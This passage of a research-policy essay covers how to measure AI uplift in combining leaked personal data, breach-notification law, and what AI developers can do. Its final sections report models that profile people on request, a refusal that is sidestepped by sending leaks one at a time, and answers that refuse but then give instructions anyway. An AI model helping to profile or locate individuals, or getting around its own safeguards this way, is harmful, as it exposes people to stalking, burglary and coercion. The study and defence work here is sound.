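Points are the better main measure here because each point corresponds to a fixed number of exposed facts. Ratios are easy to explain and allow comparisons between tests with different units, but they become unstable when the baseline is small and infinite when it is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that a model has made something newly possible. That is sensible for a person who could not do a task at all, but this test is designed so that facts that need two leaks have a baseline near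 zero in the separate conditions. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing any results and publish all four scores so that readers can calculate results on the other scales.

### Who does the work

Uplift depends on who is using the model. The proposal has three kinds of operator.

| Operator | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | A lookup service and a spreadsheet | The same, plus a chatbot and an agent |
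| Skilled analyst | Linkage software, text search and scripts | The same, plus a chatbot and an agent |
| No person | A scripted linkage program | An agent alone |

Each operator works with both pooled and separate leaks, which makes twelve conditions and three estimates of aggregation uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Without testing the agent alone, an evaluator can't tell whether the person contributed anything.

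A test that includes only people assisted by a model may underestimate what the model can do, because they may not use it well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions on a computer, some of them with several language models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. But models working alone often did better than the assisted novices, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

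Novices and analysts may also benefit differently. On the easiest hacking challenge in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical skills. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence. The novices gained most on the first questions, where AI helped them get started. With leaked data, AI might similarly help novices open a damaged file or work out what its columns mean.

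The evaluator should also compare the agent with the strongest method that does not use AI, whether a program or a person carries it out. Suppose the first example's 30% and 25% came from a scripted program, and a skilled analyst without AI scores 45% on pooled leaks and 30% on separate ones. Compared with the analyst, the agent's aggregation uplift is 10 points instead of 20. The agent may still be the greater threat because it costs less, but the 20-point figure overstates its advantage over existing methods at combining leaks.

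Keeping AI out of the comparison groups is becoming harder because search engines now answer questions with AI and some linkage programs contain small language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which the organisers blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the group without AI still reported occasional use. An evaluator needs a fixed list of permitted tools and a log of what participants actually use.

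Software that a model wrote earlier is harder to classify. A criminal might ask a model for a linkage program once and run it for years without AI. If older software could do everything the program does, it belongs with the older tools. In that case the model saved the criminal a programmer's wages, which the evaluator can report as a cost saving.

### Equal time and money

A human analyst will remember one leak while reading the next. If the analyst reads the shop's order list in the morning and the staff list in the afternoon, they will recognize the name Lindqvist and can no longer assess the two leaks separately. An agent avoids this problem by starting a fresh session for each file.

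To test human analysts, the evaluator can use three invented towns with no residents in common. One analyst reads the shop's list from the first town, the fitness app's table from the second and the staff list from the third. Two other analysts read the remaining files in different combinations, so that no analyst sees more than one leak from the same town. An assistant then lists the findings for each town side by side without interpreting them. Analysts in the pooled condition receive all three leaks from one town.

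Analysts who see the leaks pooled and analysts who see them separately should have the same total time. With three leaks, if the pooled analysts have six hours, the separate analysts should have two hours per leak. Giving them six hours per leak would triple their reading time and make pooling look less useful. The agent should likewise get a third of its computing budget for each separate leak.

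Giving people and an agent equal time is unfair to the people, because the agent can read far more in an hour and its work may cost much less. Giving them equal budgets lets the agent make many more attempts. Both comparisons are valid, but they describe different attackers. A stalker with one target has plenty of time, while a gang with a million targets has to limit what it spends on each. The evaluator should therefore score what each operator has found at several levels of spending, including 5, 20 and 100 dollars.

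### Safeguards on and off

The evaluator should run the agent once with its safeguards on and once with them off, to separate refusals from capability. The first run measures what an ordinary customer gets, and the second is closer to what a criminal could get by evading the safeguards or using an open model.

The biology and cybersecurity trials handled safeguards differently. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-up requests. By contrast, 89.6% of the participants Zhang and colleagues surveyed reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite safeguards.

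Refusals can distort aggregation uplift in particular, because a model may tidy a staff list but refuse to combine three leaks about the same woman. Suppose it refuses 40% of the pooled tasks and none of the separate ones. In the first example, its pooled score drops from 60% to 36%, and aggregation uplift falls from 20 points to minus 4. The safeguard has worked against an attacker who gives up after a refusal, but one who submits the leaks one at a time and joins the tidied rows with a script would get around it. This is another reason to include the hybrid condition.

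Usually only a model's developer can switch off its safeguards. An independent evaluator without the developer's help would have to use open models, which may be weaker than the best closed ones.

### How many results the test needs

Aggregation uplift is harder to measure precisely than total uplift because it combines four scores, each with its own random error. Detecting an aggregation uplift of a given number of points takes four times as many results in total as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups.

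The required number per condition is roughly

*n* = 4 × *σ*² × *z*² / *d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores within a condition, *d* is the smallest aggregation uplift worth detecting, and *z* depends on how much error the evaluator will accept. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, which makes *z* about 3.6. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the numbers are as follows.

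| Smallest uplift to detect | Results per condition | Results in all four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 52 | 208 |
| 10 points | 208 | 832 |
| 5 points | 832 | 3,328 |

Paleka and colleagues paid their investigators 72 dollars an hour. At that rate, 208 results from skilled analysts, each taking six hours, would cost about 90,000 dollars in wages, and detecting a 5-point effect would cost 1.4 million dollars. Tests with people are therefore practical only for large effects, while agents and scripts can produce thousands of results cheaply.

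The evaluator should treat the number of invented towns as the sample size, not the number of facts or runs. Facts about one invented family tend to be easy or hard together, and running an agent on that family fifty times reveals little about other families. Using the same towns in all four conditions also helps, because differences in difficulty between towns then largely cancel.

Experts disagree about how strict the test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends allowing only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm for new claims, because early mistakes set bad precedents. The smallest design in the table would then need about 320 results instead of 208. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger. I find their reasoning more persuasive for a safety test, provided the evaluator reports the size of the effect and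 its uncertainty instead of a verdict of safe or dangerous.

Wrong guesses about the scores can undermine a sample-size calculation. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. They assumed that 18.8% of the group without AI and 40.4% of the group with it would finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

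The results showed no clear difference, but they did not rule out harm, because the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. To claim that aggregation uplift is negligible, an evaluator should set a limit in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and show that the whole plausible range of uplift lies within it.

### Scoring the answers

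Measuring partial progress can reveal effects that a pass-or-fail score misses. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, even though they finished no more often. For leaked data, the steps might be finding the right rows, linking them, drawing the conclusion and stating it with suitable confidence. Patil and colleagues similarly recorded whether their attacker retrieved every piece correctly, which distinguishes failures to find information from failures to combine it.

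The scorer should not know who produced an answer. Hong and colleagues mixed laboratory samples from both groups before assessing them. Written answers are harder to disguise, because a fluent dossier looks like the work of a model. The evaluator can require everyone to submit the same form, with one line per claim that lists the person, the fact, the evidence and a confidence score. Software can then check most lines against the known answers, leaving a person to judge only the unclear ones.

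A later analysis of the laboratory trial shows why participants should have to commit to one answer for each question. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined a step in which participants chose pieces of DNA. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces, only some of them right. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded at the next step, so the success rate there could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original coding.

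An attacker who lists five possible homes for Marta could benefit from the same mistake. The list contains her address, but a burglar would have to try all five. Each operator should give one answer or none for each target.

### Where the leaks come from

An evaluator could build the test from synthetic leaks about invented people, from volunteers' own breached records, or from real profiles with altered details.

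| Source | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic leaks | The evaluator knows every answer and exposes nobody | They may be tidier or more predictable than real leaks |
| Volunteers' records | The leaks and mistakes are real | Volunteers are unusual, and their records mention other people |
| Altered real profiles | They keep some of the detail of real lives | A model may recognise the original person, who has not agreed |

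Synthetic leaks are the best choice for the main test. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) provides a suitable starting point, a published set of 100,000 invented adults in eight countries. They belong to 40,338 households and have employers, relatives, past addresses and former jobs. Because the generator builds each household before its members, relatives can share a surname, an address or a home phone number, so they can be mistaken for one another in realistic ways.

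The set contains structured records and no letters, emails or stealer logs, so the evaluator would have to make the leaks:

1. Choose the harmful conclusions, and decide which leaks each one needs.
2. Write the leaks in different styles, with the right clue in each. Some people should share an email address across leaks, some should share only a misspelt name and an old postcode, and some only a remark in a message.
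3. Add faults, such as missing column names, made-up birthdays, outdated addresses and rows copied from older leaks.
4. Add people who appear in only one leak, and namesakes who look like matches but are not.
5. Have analysts and software check that no single leak reveals a conclusion that should need two, and that the pooled leaks do support it.

The test could include two versions of Marta, one in which the shop's order list links her other records and one in which only a remark about payroll on her fitness account links them. A lookup service should do nearly as well as a model on the first version. The evaluator should report aggregation uplift separately for each kind of clue, because an average would mostly reflect how many of each kind the evaluator included.

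The people with no match are as important as the planted links. Selvam and Ghosh asked three models whether pairs of records described the same person. With complete evidence, all three were right at least 95% of the time in each main group of cases. When the evidence was too thin to decide, Kimi K2.6 wrongly declared a match in 38% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 7.5% and Grok 4.3 in 0.6%. A test made up only of solvable cases would not have shown these differences. But caution also left some solvable cases unanswered. On 40 pairs with an incomplete history but enough evidence to decide, GPT-5.4 declined to decide in 80% of cases and Kimi in none.

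### Realism and contamination

Selvam and Ghosh do not claim that their generated people are realistic in every respect. Their generator missed its target for matching the age, education and marital status of real populations, and it leaves out children. Nobody has checked whether the combinations of traits are typical. A leak made from such records might be easier to aggregate than a real one because its errors follow rules that the evaluator wrote.

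*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), which tests how much AI can infer from social media, uses a method that could make synthetic leaks more realistic. It draws general patterns from real users' posts, such as where private clues tend to appear, and then generates new users without copying anyone. For leaked data, an evaluator could use published counts of which fields appear together and how often addresses go out of date. The evaluator could then check the result by running standard linkage software on it. If the software finds many more matches than it does in real records of the same kind, the synthetic leaks are too clean.

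Volunteers can provide a second check. If several models rank in the same order on synthetic leaks and on volunteers' records, the synthetic test is probably measuring something real. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a safe substitute task if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. I think this is too lenient for estimating harm, since up to three quarters of the variation would remain unexplained. It may be enough to decide which models to examine further.

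Using newly invented people also reduces the risk that a model learned the answers in training. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) used newly generated patient records for this reason, and planted invented medicine names as secrets. A model is very unlikely to guess a made-up medicine name, but it might guess that a payroll manager has a degree in accounting. The evaluator should discard any fact a model can guess without the leaks.

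Web access also complicates the test. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found their test questions posted online. An agent could find a published set of synthetic leaks in the same way, so the evaluator should keep the towns used for scoring private. If the agent searches for Marta and finds nothing about her, it may conclude that she is invented and behave differently. The main test should therefore run offline, perhaps with a small invented web of staff pages and club notices.

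### Using stolen data for research

Real breach data would settle many doubts about realism, and anyone can download some of it. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) argues that research on such data appears lawful at first sight if the researchers had no part in the hack and the data were already public, but that legality does not make it ethical. Countries also differ in how they treat stolen passwords and personal records, so an evaluator needs local legal advice before downloading anything.

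Publication does not remove a victim's claim to privacy. Boustead and Herr (2020), in *Analyzing the ethical implications of research using leaked data*, cite earlier guidance that stolen private data on a public website "is still private data". Practice has been looser than this principle. Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, examined more than 20 papers and found that they treated ethical problems inconsistently or not at all. Few recorded approval from an ethics board. (This is a different Thomas from the one who led the study of hijacked Google accounts.)

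Some researchers defend using hacked data in particular cases. *Ethical conundrums* (2025) concludes that research on material taken from far-right extremists can be ethical if the researchers keep re-examining the risks. The argument is strongest when the data reveal something important that nobody could learn another way.

The case for using real leaked data is much weaker in a test of aggregation uplift, because invented people would work nearly as well. Pooling three real leaks would also cause the harm being studied, since it creates a new profile that a thief could steal from the laboratory. Sending the files to a commercial model would share them with another company.

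Using volunteers' records avoids only some of these objections. To extract one volunteer's row from a stolen database, somebody has to handle a file about millions of other people. It is safer for volunteers to request their own data from the breached companies, as European law allows, and for the evaluator to keep only the fields that leaked. However, the companies' records may have changed since the breach. Emails and order lists can also name relatives and colleagues, and the evaluator should replace their details before giving the records to any model.

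Altering real profiles can combine the weaknesses of using real profiles and invented ones. Changing Marta's name and town leaves her unusual job history intact, so a model with web access might still find her. Changing enough to hide her may break the links that made her profile realistic, for example by moving her to a town where her employer has no office. Lermen and colleagues could check their matches because people had publicly linked their own accounts, but those people had not agreed to serve as models for test victims.

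The results need some protection. An evaluator can publish the scores, the scoring method and a sample of invented leaks without revealing the agent's instructions or which real leaks would be worth combining. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep restricted registers where researchers record their plans before a trial, so that outside experts can check the work without making it public.

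### Testing newer models

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. Their difficulties included rapid changes in the models and wide differences in participants' experience with AI. During the eight-week laboratory trial, two developers released new models, which participants then began to use. An evaluator should fix the exact version of each model for the length of a trial, so that updates do not cause differences between early and late results.

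A fixed version of the test soon goes out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants a year earlier. The proposal does not require repeating the whole trial for every new model, which would be too expensive. The evaluator can rerun the scripted programs and the agent within days, on new towns from the same generator, and the older results with people remain useful until people's tools or habits change. The evaluator should keep some of the original towns in the test to distinguish a better model from an easier set of leaks.

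Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting uplift from a model's scores on public benchmarks and using human trials only for occasional checks. This may work for small updates, but it would probably have missed the change between the two hacking studies, where much of the improvement may have come from replacing a person typing into a chatbot with an agent that could run commands itself. An evaluator should therefore test each new kind of agent directly, even if it uses an old model.

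## Breach law and rules on bulk personal data

An evaluator can pool several leaks to see what they reveal together, but a company whose customer file has just leaked usually knows only about that file. It has to judge the danger within days, and its judgement largely determines whether anyone else hears about the leak.

### Two thresholds in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It must also keep an internal record of every breach.

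The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has published guidelines on judging this risk, including the risk from combining data. Under these guidelines, an organisation should consider what other data about a person may already be available and how easily someone could match its data with other information. In one example, an adoptive parent's name and address are ordinarily harmless but could do severe damage if the birth parent obtained them. In another, criminals could use a delivery company's list of customers who have paused their deliveries while on holiday. In both examples, though, the organisation can recognise the danger from what it already knows.

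Under the same guidelines, an organisation may not need to report a disclosure of data that is already public. The leak from Marta Lindqvist's shop would be harmful even if her email address and mobile number had both leaked before, because the order list shows that they belong to the same person. A company in that position would therefore be wrong to argue that its leak is harmless because earlier leaks exposed the same details.

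The EDPB gives a lot of weight to identity theft when it applies the Article 34 test. Practical Privacy's *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* notes that identity theft is a risk in every breach the EDPB would have an organisation disclose to individuals in a separate set of worked examples. The main dangers in Marta's case are burglary and coercion, which do not require anyone to impersonate her.

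A draft form for reporting breaches across the EU would give authorities little information about how the breached data could be combined with other data. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) includes a box to tick if someone could link the data with other information "without unreasonable effort". Ticking it does not open a field for describing that information, and no field covers earlier leaks elsewhere. A careful company could mention earlier leaks where it explains its risk assessment. The EDPB (2026) took comments on the form until 5 August and planned to set a timetable for its use afterwards.

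### Listed pairs in American law

Every US state has a breach notification law, and most of these laws rely on a list of sensitive items. In California, a company must tell people if someone obtains their unencrypted first name or initial and surname together with an item such as a social security number, medical information, or a bank account number with the code needed to use it. An email address also counts if the password for an online account leaked with it.

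A company can check its file against such a list without estimating any risk. But the legal test is whether one company's breach exposed both a name and a listed item. Suppose a payroll-software firm loses a file of email addresses and social security numbers without names, and a shop loses the same people's names and email addresses. A thief with both files can use the email addresses to match every social security number to a name, although neither company lost names and numbers together. Oregon partly closes this gap by requiring notice for a listed item without a name if someone could use it to commit identity theft.

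The table shows who would probably have to be told about Marta's leaks. It assumes that European law applies in the first two columns and that she lives in California in the third. The European entries are judgements that an authority might disagree with.

| What leaks | GDPR today | GDPR with the proposed threshold | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's order list | The authority | Nobody | Nobody |
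| Fitness app's user table | The authority | Nobody | Nobody |
| Employer's staff list | Possibly nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| All three, from one company | The authority and Marta | The authority and Marta | Nobody |

The bottom right entry is the most surprising: even if a single company lost Marta's home address, job title and running times, California's law would not require it to tell her. None of these is on the law's list of covered data, for which legislators chose pairs that help a thief open or use an account.

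### The proposed European threshold

The second column of the table reflects the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Organisations would notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, which is already the test for telling individuals. They would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, according to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB and EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Regulation*.

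A June draft of the member states' negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps the higher threshold and the duty to document every breach internally. Under the draft, the EDPB would also prepare common lists of cases that do and do not count as high risk, and review them at least every three years.

The EDPB and EDPS (2026) support the higher threshold, arguing that it would significantly cut paperwork without weakening the protection of personal data. (The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions.) This is plausible for a leak that really is minor. But the authority would no longer be notified of leaks that become dangerous in combination, including all three of Marta's. The loss would be limited, because today's notifications give types of data and numbers of people, not names, so an authority that received all three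 could not tell that Marta was in each.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. The business lobby group Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in Parliament's largest party group had paused its work. In November, Diario Sabemos reminded readers in *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) that no right or obligation had changed.

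### Why nobody assesses the combination

The shop can read its own order list but does not know that the fitness app has leaked, or that one of its customers manages a payroll. It could learn some of this by searching for its customers in stolen files, but that would create the profiles it is worried about.

Timing makes the problem worse. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organisation should reassess a breach if the risk changes, for example if someone later obtains the key to encrypted data. A leak of the staff list changes the risk from an old leak of the order list in much the same way, but nobody has to tell the shop, which may have closed by then. If the order list leaks last, it connects Marta's job to her home and her home to her running times on the day it leaks, but the shop would still assess it as a list of shoe orders.

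Marta is best placed to notice the danger, since she knows what she does for a living and when she goes running. But each company can conclude that its own leak is too minor to tell her about. A service such as Hunt's might alert her if it has received the files and she has signed up.

Files without names add another complication. A draft text in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) summarises case law under which a way of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or impossible in practice. This test is sensible for an honest company that receives coded records, but it is little help in predicting what a criminal will do, since the criminal has already broken the law by obtaining the files. The organisation that lost the records is usually still bound by the GDPR because it can still identify the people in them, but it should not count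 the illegality of joining stolen files as a safeguard.

### The American rule on bulk data

Some rules do take quantity and combination into account. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted when Americans can give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still included the rule after an update in July 2026.

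| Type of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a device number with an account login | 100,000 people |

A dataset that mixes these types is subject to the lowest threshold among them. Suppose a company holds locations for 600 phones and health records on 5,000 people, each below its own threshold. If the company combines them, the location threshold of 1,000 applies to the health records too, and the whole dataset is covered. The rule also covers encrypted data and data without names, so a seller cannot avoid it by removing identifiers.

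If Marta and the other people in the files were American, the rule would cover the fitness app's table as long as it included more than 10,000 people, because the rule's definition of health data includes logs of exercise habits. It probably wouldn't cover the shop's list at any size, because it excludes contact details linked only to other contact details. If somebody attached the names and addresses to the running times, the rule would cover the merged file. In this respect it comes closer to accounting for the mosaic effect than breach notification law does.

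The thresholds, like the army's old limit of five records, are a poor guide to what a file reveals. The Justice Department partly addressed this by removing the threshold for location data from listed government sites and for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about federal employees. A foreign intelligence service needs only a few such records, because the seller has already identified the targets.

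Sellers also cannot avoid the rule by splitting up a sale. The definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205* adds together all the data that passes between the same American and the same foreign party over 12 months. A broker that sells a Chinese company the locations of 400 phones on three occasions has therefore sold 1,200. But if two unconnected brokers each sell the company 600, both stay under the limit, even though the buyer still ends up with 1,200. Neither broker can see the other's sale, just as Marta's shop cannot see the fitness app's breach. The thresholds don't apply to theft, since a hacker who copies a database hasn't entered into a transaction.

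Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) notes that the thresholds may spare companies that transfer sensitive data only incidentally. Lowering them would catch more harmful sales but also bring more small companies and research partnerships under the rule.

### California's deletion platform

California's Delete Act covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. On 1 January 2026 the state opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), a website where residents can use one free request to ask every registered broker to delete their data. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) reports that there are more than 600 brokers and that the request repeats every 45 days, which matters because a broker may buy the same person's details again.

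Data brokers had to start processing deletion requests on 1 August. By then, more than 300,000 people were waiting for their data to be deleted, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). That is a large number for a new service, but less than 1% of California's population.

The act sets fines of $200 a day for each request a broker fails to carry out, so ignoring 300,000 requests for one day could cost $60 million. Actual penalties have been far smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour requests made through the platform. The state is still expanding the scheme, and in September its privacy agency, CalPrivacy, announced further legislation in *California Expands Privacy Protections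 by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

The platform reaches only registered brokers, so it cannot remove anything from a stolen file that criminals hold. It also does not cover Marta's shop, fitness app or employer, because she deals with them directly. It could still make old leaks less useful, because an attacker who finds that a leaked address is out of date can otherwise pay a broker for the current one. Deletion also leaves less for thieves to take if they break into a broker, whose files are already aggregated.

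### Assuming that other data has leaked

The easiest reform would change one assumption in the risk assessment. A company would assume that an attacker already has each customer's name, email address, phone number, home address, employer and old passwords, and then ask what its own file adds. This resembles the added-association test for classified compilations, except that a standard profile replaces the other documents. Nobody would have to search stolen files. The company behind the fitness app would see that a burglar could use its table to learn when someone at a known address is out.

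The standard profile alone would not reveal the danger in the shop's list, because the company would assume that the attacker already had everything in the list. The company would also have to ask whether the file connects identifiers that an attacker might hold separately. The EDPB could include both questions in its common list of high-risk cases if the Digital Omnibus passes, or add them to the notification form before then.

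Companies would object to the extra work. EFDPO (2026), a federation of data protection officers, already complains that parts of the draft form go beyond what Article 33 requires for an initial notification. A more serious objection is notice fatigue. If companies assume that attackers know nearly everything, many more leaks will look dangerous. Someone who receives six warnings in a year, only one of which calls for action, may ignore all six.

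Companies could avoid much of this by reporting such leaks to the authority but warning individuals only when they can name a likely attack and a useful response. "Your running times have leaked, so consider changing them if your address is public" is more useful than a general apology. But this approach requires that the authority still receive reports of lesser breaches, which the proposed European threshold would end.

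### A register of exposed data

A shared register could replace the assumption with facts. It would record which types of data had leaked for each email address or phone number, but not the data themselves. After a breach, a company could submit its customer list and learn, for instance, that the employer's name had already leaked for 62% of its customers.

Such a register would be a valuable target because a thief could learn from it which people were worth looking up and what to look for. Hashing the email addresses with a standard function would not help much, because the thief could hash any list of known addresses the same way and compare the results.

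Queries that look legitimate could also expose individuals. A company that submitted 10,000 customers and then the same list without Marta could subtract one answer from the other to learn about her, as in the attack that Denning and colleagues described in 1979. The operator would have to add noise to the answers and limit the number of queries, which would make the register less useful to small companies.

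European governments already face a milder version of this choice. The Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports, and Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* notes that regulators stressed the need to secure what organisations submit through it. The Council prefers an entry point in each country, with an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Separate national systems would limit the damage from one break-in but make it harder to notice when someone's data has leaked in several countries.

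### Keeping less and reusing fewer identifiers

Deleting data before a breach avoids these difficulties. The GDPR already forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and the draft notification form lets a company attach its policy for deleting outdated records.

Suppose a shop gains a million customers a year, each of whom buys once, and shortens its retention period from seven years to two. A thief would get two million records instead of seven million, a drop of 71%. If 10% of people move each year, the number of correct home addresses would fall from about 5.2 million to 1.9 million, or 64%. This drop is smaller because many of the older addresses were already wrong. Dates of birth do not change, so the number of correct ones would fall by the full 71%.

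A shop may have to keep invoices for tax or warranty reasons, but it can still delete some fields. Marta's mobile number is the only exact identifier that her shop order shares with the staff list. If the shop deleted customers' phone numbers a month after delivery, a lookup service could no longer use the number to connect her home to her job. Fields that link records like this should be deleted first, even when they seem less sensitive than the rest of the record.

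Another option is to stop using the same identifier everywhere. Some email services let people give each company a different address that forwards to one inbox. Austria similarly gives each person a different derived identity number in each area of government. These changes protect only future records. Companies would also have to rebuild systems that recognise customers by email address, and people who lose track of which address they gave each company may lose access to their accounts.

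They would also work better against lookup services than against language models, which can link people through what they write. In the earlier controlled test example, suppose separate email addresses reduced the older tools' score on pooled leaks from 30% to 25%, and the model's from 60% to 58%. Both attackers would find less, but aggregation uplift would rise from 20 points to 23. A government that judged the reform by aggregation uplift alone would wrongly conclude that it had made people less safe.

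### Penalising the trade in stolen data

Governments can also act against people who sell or use breach data. Since 2015, Germany has had a specific offence for people who obtain or pass on data that someone else acquired illegally, if they intend to make money or cause harm. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence covers only data that is not generally accessible, which protects people who read what is already public but may also exclude many old leaks that anyone can download.

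Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly obtain, disclose or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. Re-identifying people in anonymised data is a separate offence. The penalty for either is a fine, which may not deter a profitable lookup service.

Journalists and researchers worry about these laws because they may need to handle stolen files to verify a story, study crime or warn victims. German press-freedom campaigners unsuccessfully challenged their country's offence in the constitutional court. Germany and Britain both give some protection to journalism, and Britain also protects academic work in the public interest. But a reporter or researcher who relies on a defence may still face an investigation and legal fees before a court accepts it. Requiring proof of intent to profit or harm, as Germany does, gives more protection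 from the start, though a paid breach-notification service might still need an explicit exemption.

Enforcement would probably be most effective against lookup services, because they have to advertise to customers and take payments. So far, though, the forum takedowns that Comparitech studied have slowed the trade only briefly. Closing a service also achieves less once its customers can build their own, as the activist in Anthropic's September report did with Claude.

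## What AI developers and online platforms can do

When someone builds a lookup service with a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model may notice, and so may the operators of the websites and databases that the model searches. Nearly all the evidence on what they can detect or prevent comes from public data, so applying it to breach data is an extrapolation.

### Usage policies

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have forbidden customers to aggregate or profile other people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. The rule gives the company grounds to close an account and defines what its models should refuse and its monitoring should look for. But a blackmailer will ignore the rule, and the company still has to detect violations. A rule about sensitive information may also miss leaks like Marta Lindqvist's, which look harmless individually.

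Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social media platforms and apps with built-in AI features. Half used people's posts for those features, and most of the built-in assistants would produce a fairly complete profile of someone on request. The researchers reported their concerns to the platforms, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

### Refusals

A refusal can stop an attacker before they learn anything. Chen and colleagues recorded how often models refused to profile 30 consenting researchers. A deep research mode searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. The last column shows results for Chen and colleagues' own profiling agent.

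| Model | No web access | With web search | Deep research mode | Profiling agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | Not tested | 30% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The models refused most often without web access, when they produced almost no correct facts and so could do the least harm. Some of those refusals may only have meant that the models lacked information about the person. The models stopped refusing once they could search the web.

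Gemini's results show that a safeguard can be part of a product without being part of the model inside it. Google's deep research mode refused every request, while an agent that used the same model complied for 29 of the 30 people. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the same gap could exist wherever a company sells both a finished assistant and direct access to its model.

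The researchers also tested two defences. One was a standing instruction telling the models to refuse privacy-related tasks. It had no effect on three of the models, and it stopped GPT-4o in only 7% of attempts at one of the agent's four stages. This safeguard is weak because whoever builds an agent writes its instructions and could delete this one. Chen and colleagues recommend that developers run filters that look for repeated profiling. These might work better, but the researchers did not test any.

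The other defence was for potential victims to add text to their own web pages to distract the model or give it false information. It worked in at most 0.23% of attempts. Lermen and colleagues explain a more general difficulty, that each part of a harmful task can look harmless on its own.

More recent evidence on refusals is also discouraging. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 with 110 requests for help with surveillance. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests. Across all 110, it helped with about 71% of those that involved profiling, locating or unmasking individuals. Hussain chose the requests to explore what ChatGPT would produce, so these figures do not estimate how often it helps real stalkers.

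Some of ChatGPT's answers began with a refusal but then supplied the instructions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that used an older model. The agent stated a condition for looking up a client's sensitive profile, then ran the search without enforcing it. An evaluator who scored only the wording would have counted some of these failures as refusals.

### Account monitoring

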